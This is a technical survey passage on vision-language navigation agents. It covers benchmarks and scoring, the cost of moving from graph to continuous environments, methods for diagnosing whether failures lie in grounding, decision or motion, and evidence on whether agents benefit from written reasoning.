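# Vision-language navigation agents: why semantic reasoning often fails to connect with spatial execution

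## What a navigation agent has to do and how it is scored

In vision-language navigation (VLN), an agent uses a camera to follow a route instruction written in ordinary language. An instruction might be "Leave the kitchen, pass the sofa on your right and stop at the second door." The agent may be a robot or a simulated body inside a scanned building. It has no map and no coordinates for the goal, and the hardest part of the standard tests uses buildings it did not see in training.

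To follow this fifteen-word instruction, the agent has to split it into stages and recognise the landmarks (the way out of the kitchen, the sofa, each door) from any camera angle. It has to track its progress, including whether it has passed the sofa and how many doors have gone by. It must also choose where to go next, get there without hitting anything, and decide when to stop, because nothing in the building marks the goal. Like real directions, the instruction is ambiguous, since it is unclear whether the kitchen's own door counts as the first.

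*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) formalises the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the agent never sees the full state of the world. At step t, the agent has a position and heading sₜ and receives an observation oₜ, usually a colour image with or without depth. It chooses an action aₜ using a policy π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, I), a rule based on the instruction I and every observation so far. The run ends when the agent issues a stop action or reaches the step limit.

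*Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (Francis, Kitamura et al., 2021) distinguishes VLN from several related tasks, in which an agent might explore a house to answer a question about it, point out a named object on arrival, or ask a person for help on the way. In VLN the instructions describe the route itself, so there is a correct path as well as a correct destination.

### How the work divides inside an agent

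Recent agents increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images or video as input. In many designs, the VLM serves as the high-level model, which reads the instruction and decides what to do next. A separate motion module converts each decision into turns, steps or a continuous path. Many of these agents also produce written reasoning, or chain of thought, before deciding. In the example, this reasoning might be: "I have left the kitchen. The sofa is ahead on the right. I should walk past it and start counting doors."

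Wang and colleagues write the two parts as two policies. The high-level policy, π(qₜ | oₜ, hₜ, I), picks a nearby target q from the current observation o, a memory h and the instruction I. The low-level policy, π(a | s, q), picks the individual movements that lead to q. Only the high-level policy receives the instruction, so the low-level policy can't use what it says about the sofa unless the choice of q reflects it. Other agents instead use a single network that maps images and words directly to small movements.

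### From a graph of photographs to open floor

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task in its present form. It used Matterport3D, a collection of 10,800 panoramic photographs taken an average of 2.25 metres apart in 90 real buildings. Each camera position became a node in a graph, and an edge joined two nodes if a robot could get from one to the other. The agent moved by picking a neighbouring node, and its view switched directly to the one from that node.

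The Room-to-Room dataset (R2R) contains 21,567 instructions that crowd workers wrote for 7,189 paths through these graphs. The instructions average 29 words, and the paths are about 10 metres long and cross four to six edges. The first neural network tested on R2R stopped within 3 metres of the goal in 20.4% of runs in unseen buildings. That was only 7.2 percentage points better than a scripted agent that turned in a random direction and took five steps forward, which succeeded in 13.2% of runs. People using the same simulator succeeded in 86.4%.

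All of R2R's paths are shortest paths of similar length, so an agent can do fairly well by heading for a likely goal and mostly ignoring the words. This weakens any claim about language based on R2R scores. In *Room-Across-Room*, Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020) built a larger dataset, RxR, to address this. It has 126,000 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu, each composed from scratch by a native speaker and averaging 78 words. Its paths average 14.9 metres and vary far more in length, and 44.5% of them are not the shortest route to the goal. Human followers succeed 93.9% of the time, partly because when the first follower failed and a second succeeded, the dataset kept only the second attempt.

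Both datasets still ran on the graph. In *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020) objected that the graph gives the agent three things no robot has: a list of reachable places in a building it has supposedly never seen; flawless travel between those places, over metres of floor and around obstacles; and exact knowledge of its own position. They therefore moved the R2R paths into Habitat, a simulator that Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) presented in *Habitat*.

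Habitat renders views from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a scanned building at thousands of frames per second, and a simulated body can stand anywhere on free floor. In the original experiments, the body is a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 0.2 metres wide. If it hits a wall, it may slide along it or stay put, so a forward command does not always produce a full step. The simulator can add motor noise, but Savva and colleagues left it off, so the body otherwise moves exactly as commanded.

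In the continuous version of the task, the agent has four actions: forward 0.25 metres, left 15 degrees, right 15 degrees, and stop. An average hop on the old graph takes nine forward steps plus turns, and a typical path takes about 56 actions. An instruction such as "turn left and enter the hallway" now means turning an unknown number of times until a hallway comes into view. Krantz and colleagues were able to transfer 77% of the R2R paths to the continuous version. Holes in the reconstruction, or furniture that someone had moved between photographs, blocked most of the others.

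The result is R2R-CE. Researchers most often cite its validation set of unseen buildings, which holds 1,839 runs in 11 buildings, according to the project's *VLN-CE Dataset* page. The organisers of Google's *RxR-Habitat Competition* made the companion test, RxR-CE, by porting the RxR paths to Habitat with the same code, again losing some paths.

### Scoring one run

Suppose the second door in the example lies 10 metres from the start along the shortest walkable route. The agent leaves the kitchen, passes the sofa, walks by the second door and stops at the third, 4 metres further on, after covering 14 metres in total. The last column of the table gives the scores it would have received if it had taken the same route but stopped 2 metres past the second door.

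| Measure | Definition for one run | Stops 4 m past | Stops 2 m past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation error | walkable distance from the stopping place to the goal | 4 m | 2 m |
| Success | 1 if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oracle success | 1 if the agent is within 3 m of the goal at any moment | 1 | 1 |
| SPL | success × shortest route ÷ the longer of path walked and shortest route | 0 × 10/14 = 0 | 1 × 10/12 = 0.83 |

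A benchmark score is the average over all runs. The average of the success column is the success rate (SR), which most papers report first.

Several of these rules come from *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, by a working group of navigation researchers (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The group insisted that the agent declare when it has finished, because an agent that merely wanders past the goal has not shown that it recognised it. They also wanted distance measured along the walkable route, since a point one metre away through a wall may be a long walk. Their default success threshold was twice the width of the agent's body, or 0.4 metres for a body 0.2 metres wide. VLN researchers instead kept the threshold R2R already used, 3 metres, which is roughly one hop. In a corridor with doors 2 metres apart, an agent that stops at the third door instead of the second is therefore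 scored as successful.

Oracle success counts a run as successful if it would have succeeded had somebody else chosen when to stop. The first R2R agent scored 26.6% on this measure and 20.4% on ordinary success. Wang and colleagues read a wide gap between the two as a sign that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop. That's a reasonable first guess, but the invented run shows another possible cause. An agent that overlooked the first door would also walk past the second one, even if its stopping rule were sound.

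SPL, success weighted by path length, comes from the same working group. Over N runs it is

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ the length of the path the agent took. It compresses two quantities into one, so it needs the success rate beside it. An agent that succeeds in half its runs by perfect routes scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary.

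SPL also penalizes agents for following instructions that describe a roundabout route. RxR paths are on average 27.4% longer than the shortest path. An agent that follows a path of that average length exactly scores 1/1.274, or about 0.78, while one that ignores the instruction and takes the shortest path to the goal can score 1. R2R-CE has a milder form of the problem because its reference paths, the recorded correct routes, are shortest on the old graph but not necessarily on open floor, as Krantz and co-authors acknowledge in the supplement to their 2020 paper.

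For that reason many papers add a measure of how closely the agent kept to the reference path. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, proposed normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW). The procedure matches the points of the agent's path Q to those of the reference path R, in order and from start to finish, in the way that makes the summed distance between matched points smallest. That sum is DTW(R, Q), and the score is

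nDTW = exp(−DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d))

where |R| is the number of reference points and d the success threshold of 3 metres. A perfect match scores 1. If the sum comes to 3 metres for every reference point, the score is e⁻¹, about 0.37. Ilharco and colleagues asked nine people to rank simulated paths by which one they would want a robot to take, given the path they had told it to follow. In 254 of the 263 sets where the two measures differed, nDTW agreed with the human ranking better than navigation error did.

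The path an agent takes matters as well as whether it reaches the goal. Krantz and colleagues trained their simplest continuous agent three times: with all its inputs, without colour images (it kept depth), and without the instruction. Success rates in unseen buildings were 20%, 17% and 17%, respectively, so the agent trained without the instruction did almost as well as the one trained with everything. These were weak agents from 2020, and today's are much stronger, but the result is still a reason not to treat success as proof that an agent understood the route.

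### What removing the graph cost

Krantz and colleagues' best agent reached 32% success in unseen buildings. To compare it with agents trained on the graph, they converted its routes back into graph hops and submitted them to the R2R leaderboard. It scored 24%, against 43% for a graph agent of similar design and 51% for the strongest one in their comparison. As they point out, the comparison is unfair to the continuous agent, because about a fifth of the R2R paths are impossible to walk in the reconstruction and the conversion loses some successes.

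Hong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments*, ran a cleaner test by keeping one agent design inside Habitat and varying only whether it had the graph's list of open directions and whether it could jump to the next node. The agent succeeded in 39.3% of runs with both and 27.3% with neither. Most of the graph's value came from the list of directions, which alone raised the success rate to 37.7%, even though the agent had to walk in quarter-metre steps. Jumping alone raised it to only 28.3%.

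The most detailed account is by Krantz and Lee (2022), in *Sim-2-Sim Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments*. They took an agent that succeeded in 61% of runs on the graph and moved it to the continuous setting one change at a time. It ended at 43%. They attribute the fall as follows:

- 1 point to the slightly harder subset of paths that survived the conversion
- 1 point to views rendered from the reconstruction in place of photographs (3 points before they retrained the agent on such views)
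- 5 points to a real motion module in place of instant jumps
- 12 points to having to predict candidate positions instead of reading them off the graph

The items add up to 19, but the fall is 18, because Krantz and Lee measured the first two separately, each starting from the same 61%.

Krantz and Lee first gave the agent the graph's own candidates, rounded to a flat grid with cells 0.2 metres deep and 7.5 degrees wide. This change alone lowered success from 55% to 49%. Stairs account for about half of the 12-point drop in success, since the predictor seldom proposed a position on them. The finished agent succeeded in 19% of runs with more than a metre of climb or descent and in 48% of the others. The agent's way of matching words to pictures had hardly changed, but it lacked good places to choose from.

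Agents designed for open floor have since more than made up the loss, with published success rates in 2026 of around 70% on R2R-CE and 75% on RxR-CE. But the loss revealed that agents had relied on the graph for precision. The graph's nodes were the only possible choices, so every decision named an exact, reachable place. Without the graph, agents have to identify such places themselves.

### Three links, two breaks

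Li, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounding VLN* that two faults still keep agents built on VLMs from connecting what they understand with what they do.

One problem is reasoning that is not tied to visual evidence. For example, the model writes that it has passed the sofa when it has actually passed an armchair and the sofa is still around the corner. The statement is fluent and fits the instruction, but it doesn't identify a place in the image where anyone could check it. The agent then counts doors from the wrong starting point.

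The other is a decision that names no exact spatial goal. The model may have understood everything and decided to "go on towards the second door", but the motion module receives only a phrase or a turn command, without a specific position to reach. A decision can be expressed as plain words, a single step, a nearby candidate position or a point in the image, and these forms differ in how much information about the intended place reaches the motion module.

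Between the camera and the wheels, then, information has to cross three links:

**camera image → reasoning → decision → motion**

| Link | What has to hold | How it can fail in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Image to reasoning | claims about landmarks and progress match what the camera shows | the text says the sofa is behind the agent while it is still ahead |
| Reasoning to decision | the decision follows from the reasoning and names a definite place | the text says the second door is further on, and the agent stops at the first |
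| Decision to motion | the motion module can reach the place intended | the target is right, and the agent jams against the sofa on the way |

When a model reasons without visual evidence, the link from image to reasoning has failed. A missing spatial goal is a failure at the next link, where the model makes its decision, but it usually becomes visible only in the motion, when the robot sets off in roughly the right direction and ends up somewhere else. A failure at any of the three links can leave the agent more than 3 metres from the second door, and the attempt then counts as zero in the success rate, whichever link failed.

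## Finding which link broke when a run fails

A builder can't tell from the success rate which link to repair, so each link needs its own test. It makes sense to run the tests in the order information travels, because a false claim about the sofa makes everything after it hard to interpret.

| Link | Test | Result that points to a fault here | Kinds of agent tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to reasoning | check each visual claim in the written reasoning against the camera images | false claims, especially ones whose correction rescues the run | navigation, driving, manipulation |
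| Reasoning to decision | rewrite the reasoning, keep the images the same, and compare decisions | the decision stays the same, or changes just as much for nonsense | driving, manipulation |
| Decision to motion | replace the motion module with an ideal one | success rises | navigation |

The standard scores also offer a free hint about stopping, in the gap between oracle success and success.

### Checking claims against the image

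The checker first splits the written reasoning into separate claims. For example, "I have left the kitchen. The sofa is ahead on the right" contains two claims. The checker can test the claim about the sofa against the current image alone, but it also needs earlier images to test the claim about the kitchen.

Research on self-driving cars suggests two precautions. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, judged a model's reasoning without looking at the path it had planned, so that a bad path would not bias their judgment of the reasoning. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, excluded claims they could not confirm or refute from the images instead of counting them as errors.

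Yu and colleagues examined 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia that writes a short piece of reasoning and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. They accepted the reasoning only if the scene supported it, the proposed manoeuvre was safe, and the manoeuvre followed from the stated reasons. Fifty of the 150 failed, 43 of them because of a claim that the scene did not support. The reasoning passed in 61 of 75 cases that involved keeping to a lane, but in only 16 of 42 that involved changing lanes, where the model had to work out the lane layout or find a gap. The researchers chose scenes for variety, and one annotator labelled most of the outputs alone, so the one-third failure rate is not an estimate for ordinary driving. Still, following an instruction such as "the second door past the sofa" is more like changing lanes than keeping to one, because the agent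 has to work out the layout.

Li and colleagues checked navigation agents' visual claims by hand in 100 R2R-CE runs and found that correct claims and correct actions tend to occur together. This alone does not show that a false claim caused a wrong action, because a dark or cluttered view could cause both errors.

### Following the reasoning through to the motion

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) extended the check to every step from observation to action. Vision-language-action models turn images and words into motion, and the ones the researchers studied also write out their reasoning along the way. Their driving model produces a scene description, a justification, a named manoeuvre such as "yield", and a path. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to judge whether each part fitted the one before it and whether the path fitted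 the justification. Gemini's judgements matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of cases, depending on the check.

The table gives the share of outputs that passed each check on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The researchers trained the first version only to imitate recorded driving. They then trained two copies further with reinforcement learning, rewarding one for accurate paths only and the other for both accuracy and consistency.

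| Check | Imitation only | Rewarded for accuracy | Rewarded for accuracy and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| justification fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| path fits the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| overall | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

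The model almost always names a manoeuvre that suits its justification, and both of these are text. Most problems arise in matching the text to the image and the path to the text. Li and colleagues find problems at roughly the same two points in navigation agents, although the models and tasks are different.

Adding the consistency reward made the average path error about 4% larger than with the accuracy reward alone. Foutter and colleagues hoped the reward would help in rare situations, and they tested this by painting hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is roughly five scenes against three, which is weak evidence for the claimed benefit.

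Yu and colleagues also compared the reasoning with the planned path, but only for the 100 outputs whose reasoning they had accepted. In 26 of these, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but checking only for mismatches would miss the two unsafe paths that matched the reasoning.

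Automating the comparison was difficult because words describe a manoeuvre relative to the road, while a path is a list of coordinates. A monitor given only the coordinates could mistake an ordinary bend for a move to one side. When Yu and colleagues added the path's distance from the centre of the lane, the monitor's F1 score, which balances missed mismatches against false alarms, rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, depending on which language model it used. A navigation monitor would presumably need the floor plan for the same reason, since an agent told to go straight along a curving corridor has to turn.

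### Why agreement does not show that the reasoning mattered

When an agent writes "the door is ahead, so I go forward" and then goes forward, the sentence may have caused the movement. But the agent also sees the door, and the image may have caused both the sentence and the movement separately. In that case, deleting the sentence would not change the movement.

Foutter and colleagues make the same point formally. For a set C of pairs (u, v), where u comes before v in the chain, they define

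F = ∏ R(u, v), over all pairs in C

where R is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if they are not. F is therefore 1 only if every pair passes. They show that if the action really is computed through the reasoning, and the judge makes no mistakes, F must be 1. The converse fails, because a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning while computing its action along another route.

They define reasoning that drives the action by an experiment. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the path turn right, and the image must have no other channel through which it could reverse the change. Taken literally, this is too strict for a robot whose motion module has to use the camera to avoid a chair. A more practical test is whether changing the meaning of the reasoning shifts the decision in the expected direction.

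*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a driving model's stated intention (to speed up, hold speed or slow down) matched what it did, and found a case in which this agreement was misleading. ORION's intentions matched its actions in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5's match rate fell as low as 13% in one condition, partly because it kept writing that it should slow down after it had already slowed to a crawl.

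The researchers then replaced the models' reasoning while keeping the images the same. The replacement text affected ORION's driving regardless of its meaning. Inserting reasoning that ORION had written at a moment when it braked shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next three seconds in 81.9% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into gibberish had almost the same effect (81.4% of steps and 0.43 metres), and repeating the single word "depicts" had a larger one (90.4% and 0.85 metres).

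The meaning of the reasoning text affected Alpamayo 1.5's planned driving. On an empty road, reasoning about a stopped car shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and reasoning that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers inserted the stopped-car text at every step, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The researchers treat these effect sizes as upper bounds because the simulator's images differ from the model's training data, which may have made it rely more on words than usual.

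### Rewriting the reasoning

These experiments supply most of the design for a test of the second link:

1. Put the agent's own reasoning back through the editing procedure. The decision should not change. In all 24 of Nguyen and colleagues' control runs, the difference was exactly zero.
2. Change one claim that ought to matter, after writing down which way the decision should move.
3. Shuffle the words of the edited text. If the effect survives, the meaning did not cause it.

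In the running example, the tester could change "the sofa is still ahead" to "I have passed the sofa" and see whether the agent starts counting doors. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes other edits across four driving models: planting a mistake in the stated decision, negating it or swapping it. The test works only for agents that write their reasoning before they decide, because editing an explanation written afterwards can't change the decision.

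Work by Karnik and colleagues shows that a builder should run this test before spending effort on better reasoning. They trained a separate model to predict, from the image and partial reasoning, whether the finished reasoning would be correct. When it predicted that the reasoning would be wrong, their system steered the next words towards a better continuation without changing the driving or manipulation model itself.

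With Alpamayo 1.5, this raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced collisions on a difficult subset of scenes by 30.4%. In one example, the model had used the green light for traffic going straight instead of its own yellow left-turn arrow. Given the corrected reasoning, it slowed to a stop. With DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm, the share of correct claims about whether it was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success at the tasks hardly changed. Checking this robot's claims against images would have exposed a real fault, but fixing it would have hardly improved task success.

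The same arm model can nevertheless depend heavily on its reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which DeepThinkVLA received a corrupted instruction together with the reasoning it had written for the correct one. This reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to the corruption. Only language identified the goal in these tasks, whereas the camera may already show whether the gripper holds an object, so a sentence about that adds little.

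Route following falls in between. The camera shows the doors, but only the instruction tells the agent which one to choose, so reasoning could matter a good deal. However, Karnik and colleagues report that earlier work on DeepThinkVLA found its actions sensitive to the names of objects but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. A navigation agent with that weakness would respond to "sofa" and "door" in an instruction but not to "past" or "second".

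Whether navigation agents have this weakness is unknown. The published experiments that rewrite a model's reasoning appear to cover only driving and manipulation.

### Replacing the motion module

To test the third link, the tester keeps the high-level model unchanged and replaces the motion module with an ideal path follower. If the success rate rises, the motion module was causing some runs to fail even though the high-level decisions were good enough to succeed. Krantz and Lee made the same comparison in reverse when they replaced the graph's instant jumps with a real motion module, and the success rate fell.

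DualVLN, a newer agent presented in *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025), gives a less expected result. Its high-level model marks a pixel goal, a point in the current image that the agent should move towards. A learned motion module turns this goal into a path, using internal features from the high-level model and a stream of fresh images. Li and colleagues report results for the complete agent and for its high-level model combined with Habitat's Shortest Path Follower, which takes the shortest walkable route to the point it is given.

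| Measure | Learned motion module | Ideal path follower |
|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE success | 64.3% | 60.9% |
| R2R-CE oracle success | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| RxR-CE success | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| RxR-CE navigation error | 4.58 m | 5.71 m |
| RxR-CE nDTW | 70.0 | 46.8 |

On R2R-CE, the agent does 3.4 points worse with ideal motion. About 39% of runs fail even though the follower can reach every reachable point exactly, so poor execution can't explain those failures. The remaining explanation is the high-level model, which may have put its goals in the wrong place or stopped at the wrong time.

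Badly placed goals would also explain why the learned module does better. The ideal follower goes exactly where the goal is placed, so if the high-level model marks a point slightly too far to the left, the follower goes there even if the point is on the wrong side of a doorway. The learned module can treat the goal more like a hint. Wei and colleagues found that it coped with goals on or near an obstacle as long as the direction was right, but not with large errors or goals entirely in the wrong place. A good motion module can therefore hide small mistakes in the high-level model's decisions.

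On RxR-CE, success rises by 2.1 points, which alone would suggest that the learned module was at fault, but the other scores are evidence against this. The average run ends more than a metre further from the goal, and nDTW, the route-following score, falls by a third. For a single run, an nDTW of 0.70 means about 1.1 metres of accumulated mismatch per reference point, and 0.468 means about 2.3 metres. One would expect this combination of results if a follower walked accurately to misplaced goals.

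Swapping the motion module confounds the test because the new module takes different paths, which changes the views the high-level model receives. If those views are unlike the ones in its training data, the model may place worse goals. Wei and colleagues raised this problem after replacing their module with two existing planners, in a separate simulator and with perfect depth information. Success in unseen buildings fell from 63.6% to 58.7% with one planner and 47.1% with the other. They attributed the drop to both the unfamiliar paths and the planners' sensitivity to small errors in the goal, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

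The same doubt applies to the ideal follower, to the extent that its paths differ from the training paths. One way to settle it would be to record the views from ordinary runs and measure where the high-level model places its goals in them, without moving the agent. Replacing the motion module could not have caused any errors found this way.

### Reading the stopping gap

DualVLN comes within 3 metres of the goal in 70.7% of R2R-CE runs and stops there in 64.3%. The remaining 6.4% of runs, in which the agent gets close enough but fails to stop there, account for about 18% of all its failures. In the other 82% of failures, the agent never comes within 3 metres of the goal, so improving only its stopping decisions would not help.

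With the ideal follower, the gap is slightly wider, at 7.4 points. Better motion does not close it, which is consistent with the high-level model deciding when to stop. The tester can't tell from the gap alone whether the agent missed the stop or miscounted the doors. If the agent writes out its reasoning, the tester can read what it wrote when it was nearest the goal. If it wrote "one more door to go", the fault lies in the reasoning.

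### Deciding which error to blame

A long run usually contains several errors, and many are harmless. For example, an agent may call an armchair a sofa in a room it was about to leave. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes an error, where one part of the agent gives a wrong output, from a failure, where the agent does not complete its task. Its method, CanTest, looks for the errors that cause failures.

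CanTest divides a navigation agent into four capabilities and checks each at every step:

- **Perception:** do the objects that the agent reports match those that a separate image-labelling model finds?
- **Memory:** does its record of the route match what it passed?
- **Planning:** does its planned route match that of an expert with the full map, as measured by nDTW?
- **Decision:** does its next action match its own plan?

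After a failed run, CanTest goes back to each error, replaces it with the correct output and lets the agent continue from there. If the run then succeeds, the error counts as a cause. If several errors qualify, CanTest attributes the failure to the earliest one.

The researchers tried this on three navigation agents in Habitat, with instructions written by a language model. Some instructions name a room and an object without describing the route, so the task differs somewhat from R2R-CE. CanTest searches for instructions that are likely to cause failures and balances the search across the four capabilities, so its totals don't show how often each capability fails in normal use. The comparison with randomly generated instructions is more informative. The shares below are calculated from the researchers' counts.

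| Agent | Perception | Memory | Planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 25% | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| MGDM | 30% | 20% | 24% | 26% |
| Mem2Ego | 30% | 16% | 24% | 31% |

No single capability dominates. The decision column is the most surprising, because in between a quarter and a third of the failures, the agent departed from its own plan and would have succeeded if it had followed the plan at that step. This is the closest thing to a test of the second link on navigation agents, although CanTest replaces the output of a whole capability rather than editing sentences in the agent's reasoning.

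Chen and colleagues also report that correct outputs repaired 81–97% of the failures that CanTest had found, with the highest rates for decisions and the lowest for memory. They take this as evidence that their correct outputs are reliable, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. CanTest identifies an error as the cause of a failure only if correcting it makes the run succeed, which partly guarantees high repair rates.

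Attributing a failure to the earliest error is also a convention. If the agent misses the sofa at step 10 and ignores its own plan at step 30, and correcting either would have saved the run, CanTest records a perception failure. A builder might find the fault at step 30 much easier to fix, so it is worth recording every error whose correction would have saved the run, not just the earliest.

Substituting correct outputs requires a map, an expert route and the ability to restart a run from any step. A simulator provides all three. For real robots, Chen and colleagues suggest having people check a few important outputs, such as the landmarks the agent reports or its next planned positions.

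## Deciding whether the agent should reason in words before it moves

Written reasoning gives testers something to check, but an agent can move without it. Builders have tried five arrangements, which differ in whether and when the high-level model writes its reasoning.

| Arrangement | What the model writes at each decision |
|---|---|
| No written reasoning | "turn left 15 degrees" |
| Reasoning first | where the sofa and doors are, then the action |
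| Reasoning afterwards | the action, then an explanation of it |
| Reasoning in training only | the action alone, although the model practised writing explanations in training |
| Reasoning when needed | usually the action alone, with reasoning first at some steps |

Language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps, and finding "the second door past the sofa" looks like that kind of problem. But writing out the steps takes time, and each sentence can introduce an error.

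### One model, four arrangements

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the first four arrangements on R2R-CE in *Aux-Think*. They trained NVILA-lite, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, on 320,000 steps along the correct routes. Each step came with the correct action and a reasoning trace, a passage of reasoning written by the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B for NVILA-lite to imitate.

In the training-only arrangement, the model learned to act and to reason as two separate tasks, with a different prompt for each. On test runs the researchers used only the prompt for acting. The results for unseen buildings were:

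| Arrangement | Success | Oracle success | SPL | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 35.1% | 43.7% | 30.2 | 1.25 s |
| Reasoning first | 11.4% | 19.3% | 8.6 | 30.62 s |
| Reasoning afterwards | 29.0% | 35.1% | 23.8 | 28.97 s |
| Reasoning in training only | 41.3% | 47.6% | 35.8 | 1.25 s |

In about four out of five runs, the agent that reasoned first never came within 3 metres of the goal, so a better stopping rule would have helped in few of them. On tasks that needed more than 70 steps, success approached zero for both agents that wrote out their reasoning, while the agent that reasoned only during training did much better. Wang, Wang and colleagues call the drop "inference-time reasoning collapse", where inference means using a model after training.

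Training an agent on reasoning traces improves its navigation, but another change to training can help as much. In an experiment without traces, training the model to predict its next three actions instead of one raised its success rate from 35.1% to 41.4%, the same gain that the traces had given. The two gains overlap, because the agent already trained on traces and on reconstructing instructions from images gained only 1.8 points from predicting three actions. With all of these additions and 1.6 million extra training examples, it reached 54.8%.

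### Why reasoning first did so badly

The researchers blame a mismatch between training and use. Every reasoning trace in the training data came from an agent on the correct route. An agent that turns into the wrong corridor has seen no examples of how to reason there, so it may write something that would have been true on the route. It then acts on that text and moves further off course, where its reasoning gets worse.

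This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The agent without written reasoning also learned only from correct routes and also strays from them, yet it succeeds three times as often. The explanation must also assume that straying disrupts an agent that reasons in writing more than one that acts directly.

The collapse on long tasks doesn't establish that premise, because a higher error rate from the start would produce the same collapse. An agent with a constant 2% chance of a fatal error at each step would survive 70 steps 24% of the time, while one with a constant 6% chance would survive them about 1% of the time.

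The result for the agent that explained itself after acting is even harder to account for. Its explanation comes too late to affect the current action, and it can't affect the next one because the model then receives only the instruction and images. Its 6-point loss must therefore come from training, though chance may account for part of it, since each setting has only one reported result.

One candidate is diluted training. An action takes a few words and a typical trace 200 to 300, so most of what the model practises is prose. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the reasoning less weight in training:

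| Weight on the reasoning | Reasoning first | Reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 29.0% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 30.8% |
| 0.01 | 12.2% | 29.3% |

Dilution seems to explain some of the drop in performance, but neither agent came close to the 35.1% reached by the agent without reasoning. The test is also confounded for the agent that reasons first, because with a lower weight the agent learns to reason less well and then has to act on that worse reasoning.

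The traces themselves may also be part of the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was given the correct action before it wrote the reasons for it, and its prompt encouraged phrases such as "wait" and "Hmm". The traces therefore justify a known answer, while the smaller model has to find the answer itself. Training on them as a separate task still helped, but text can teach a model what to look for without being accurate enough to guide its movements. Traces that were shorter, written without access to the answer, or tied to image coordinates, as in *GroundingVLN*, might have worked better.

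A fairly small experiment would help separate these explanations. The tester could show the reasoning-first agent images from recorded correct routes and score only its next action. If the agent does well on these images but badly in its own runs, it is failing because it strays from the route. If it does badly on these images too, the problem is in the traces or the training. A larger test would add traces from wrong turns to the training data.

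Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts. But the agents that wrote out their reasoning succeeded too rarely to learn much from their successes, and training was slow, with only 600 steps in 48 hours.

### The time each decision takes

A route that needs 30 decisions takes over 15 minutes of thinking at 30.62 seconds per decision, compared with 38 seconds at 1.25 seconds per decision. The longer delay also means that the agent acts on a view of the corridor that is half a minute old, and a person may have stepped into its path since then. Reasoning after choosing the action doesn't have to cause this delay, because the robot could start moving as soon as the model has written the action.

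The time and computation that reasoning takes depend mainly on how much the model writes. *LightNav-0* (2026) describes an agent that writes a short, fixed amount of reasoning for every decision. *AdaNav* (2025) instead describes an agent trained to decide when and how to reason, with a penalty for the time reasoning takes.

Reasoning in pictures can also be slow. CoT-VLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, generates an image of what it expects to see before it acts. *FANTASYVLN* (Zuo, Mu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced 0.19 actions per second, or about one every five seconds. Models of similar size that predicted actions directly produced about one per second.

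### Asking for reasoning in the prompt

With a general-purpose model, a builder can ask for reasoning in the prompt instead of training the model to do it. Zhao, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested this in *VLN-MME* with six models on the older graph version of the task. At each step, the model saw four photographs covering the full circle, with numbered markers on the places it could go next, and had to pick a number. Some prompts also asked it to reason first, to reflect on its choice and revise it if necessary, or to do both.

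The table gives success rates on R2R instructions for three of the models, when the agent kept a written summary of its route.

| Model | No such request | Reasoning | Reasoning and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
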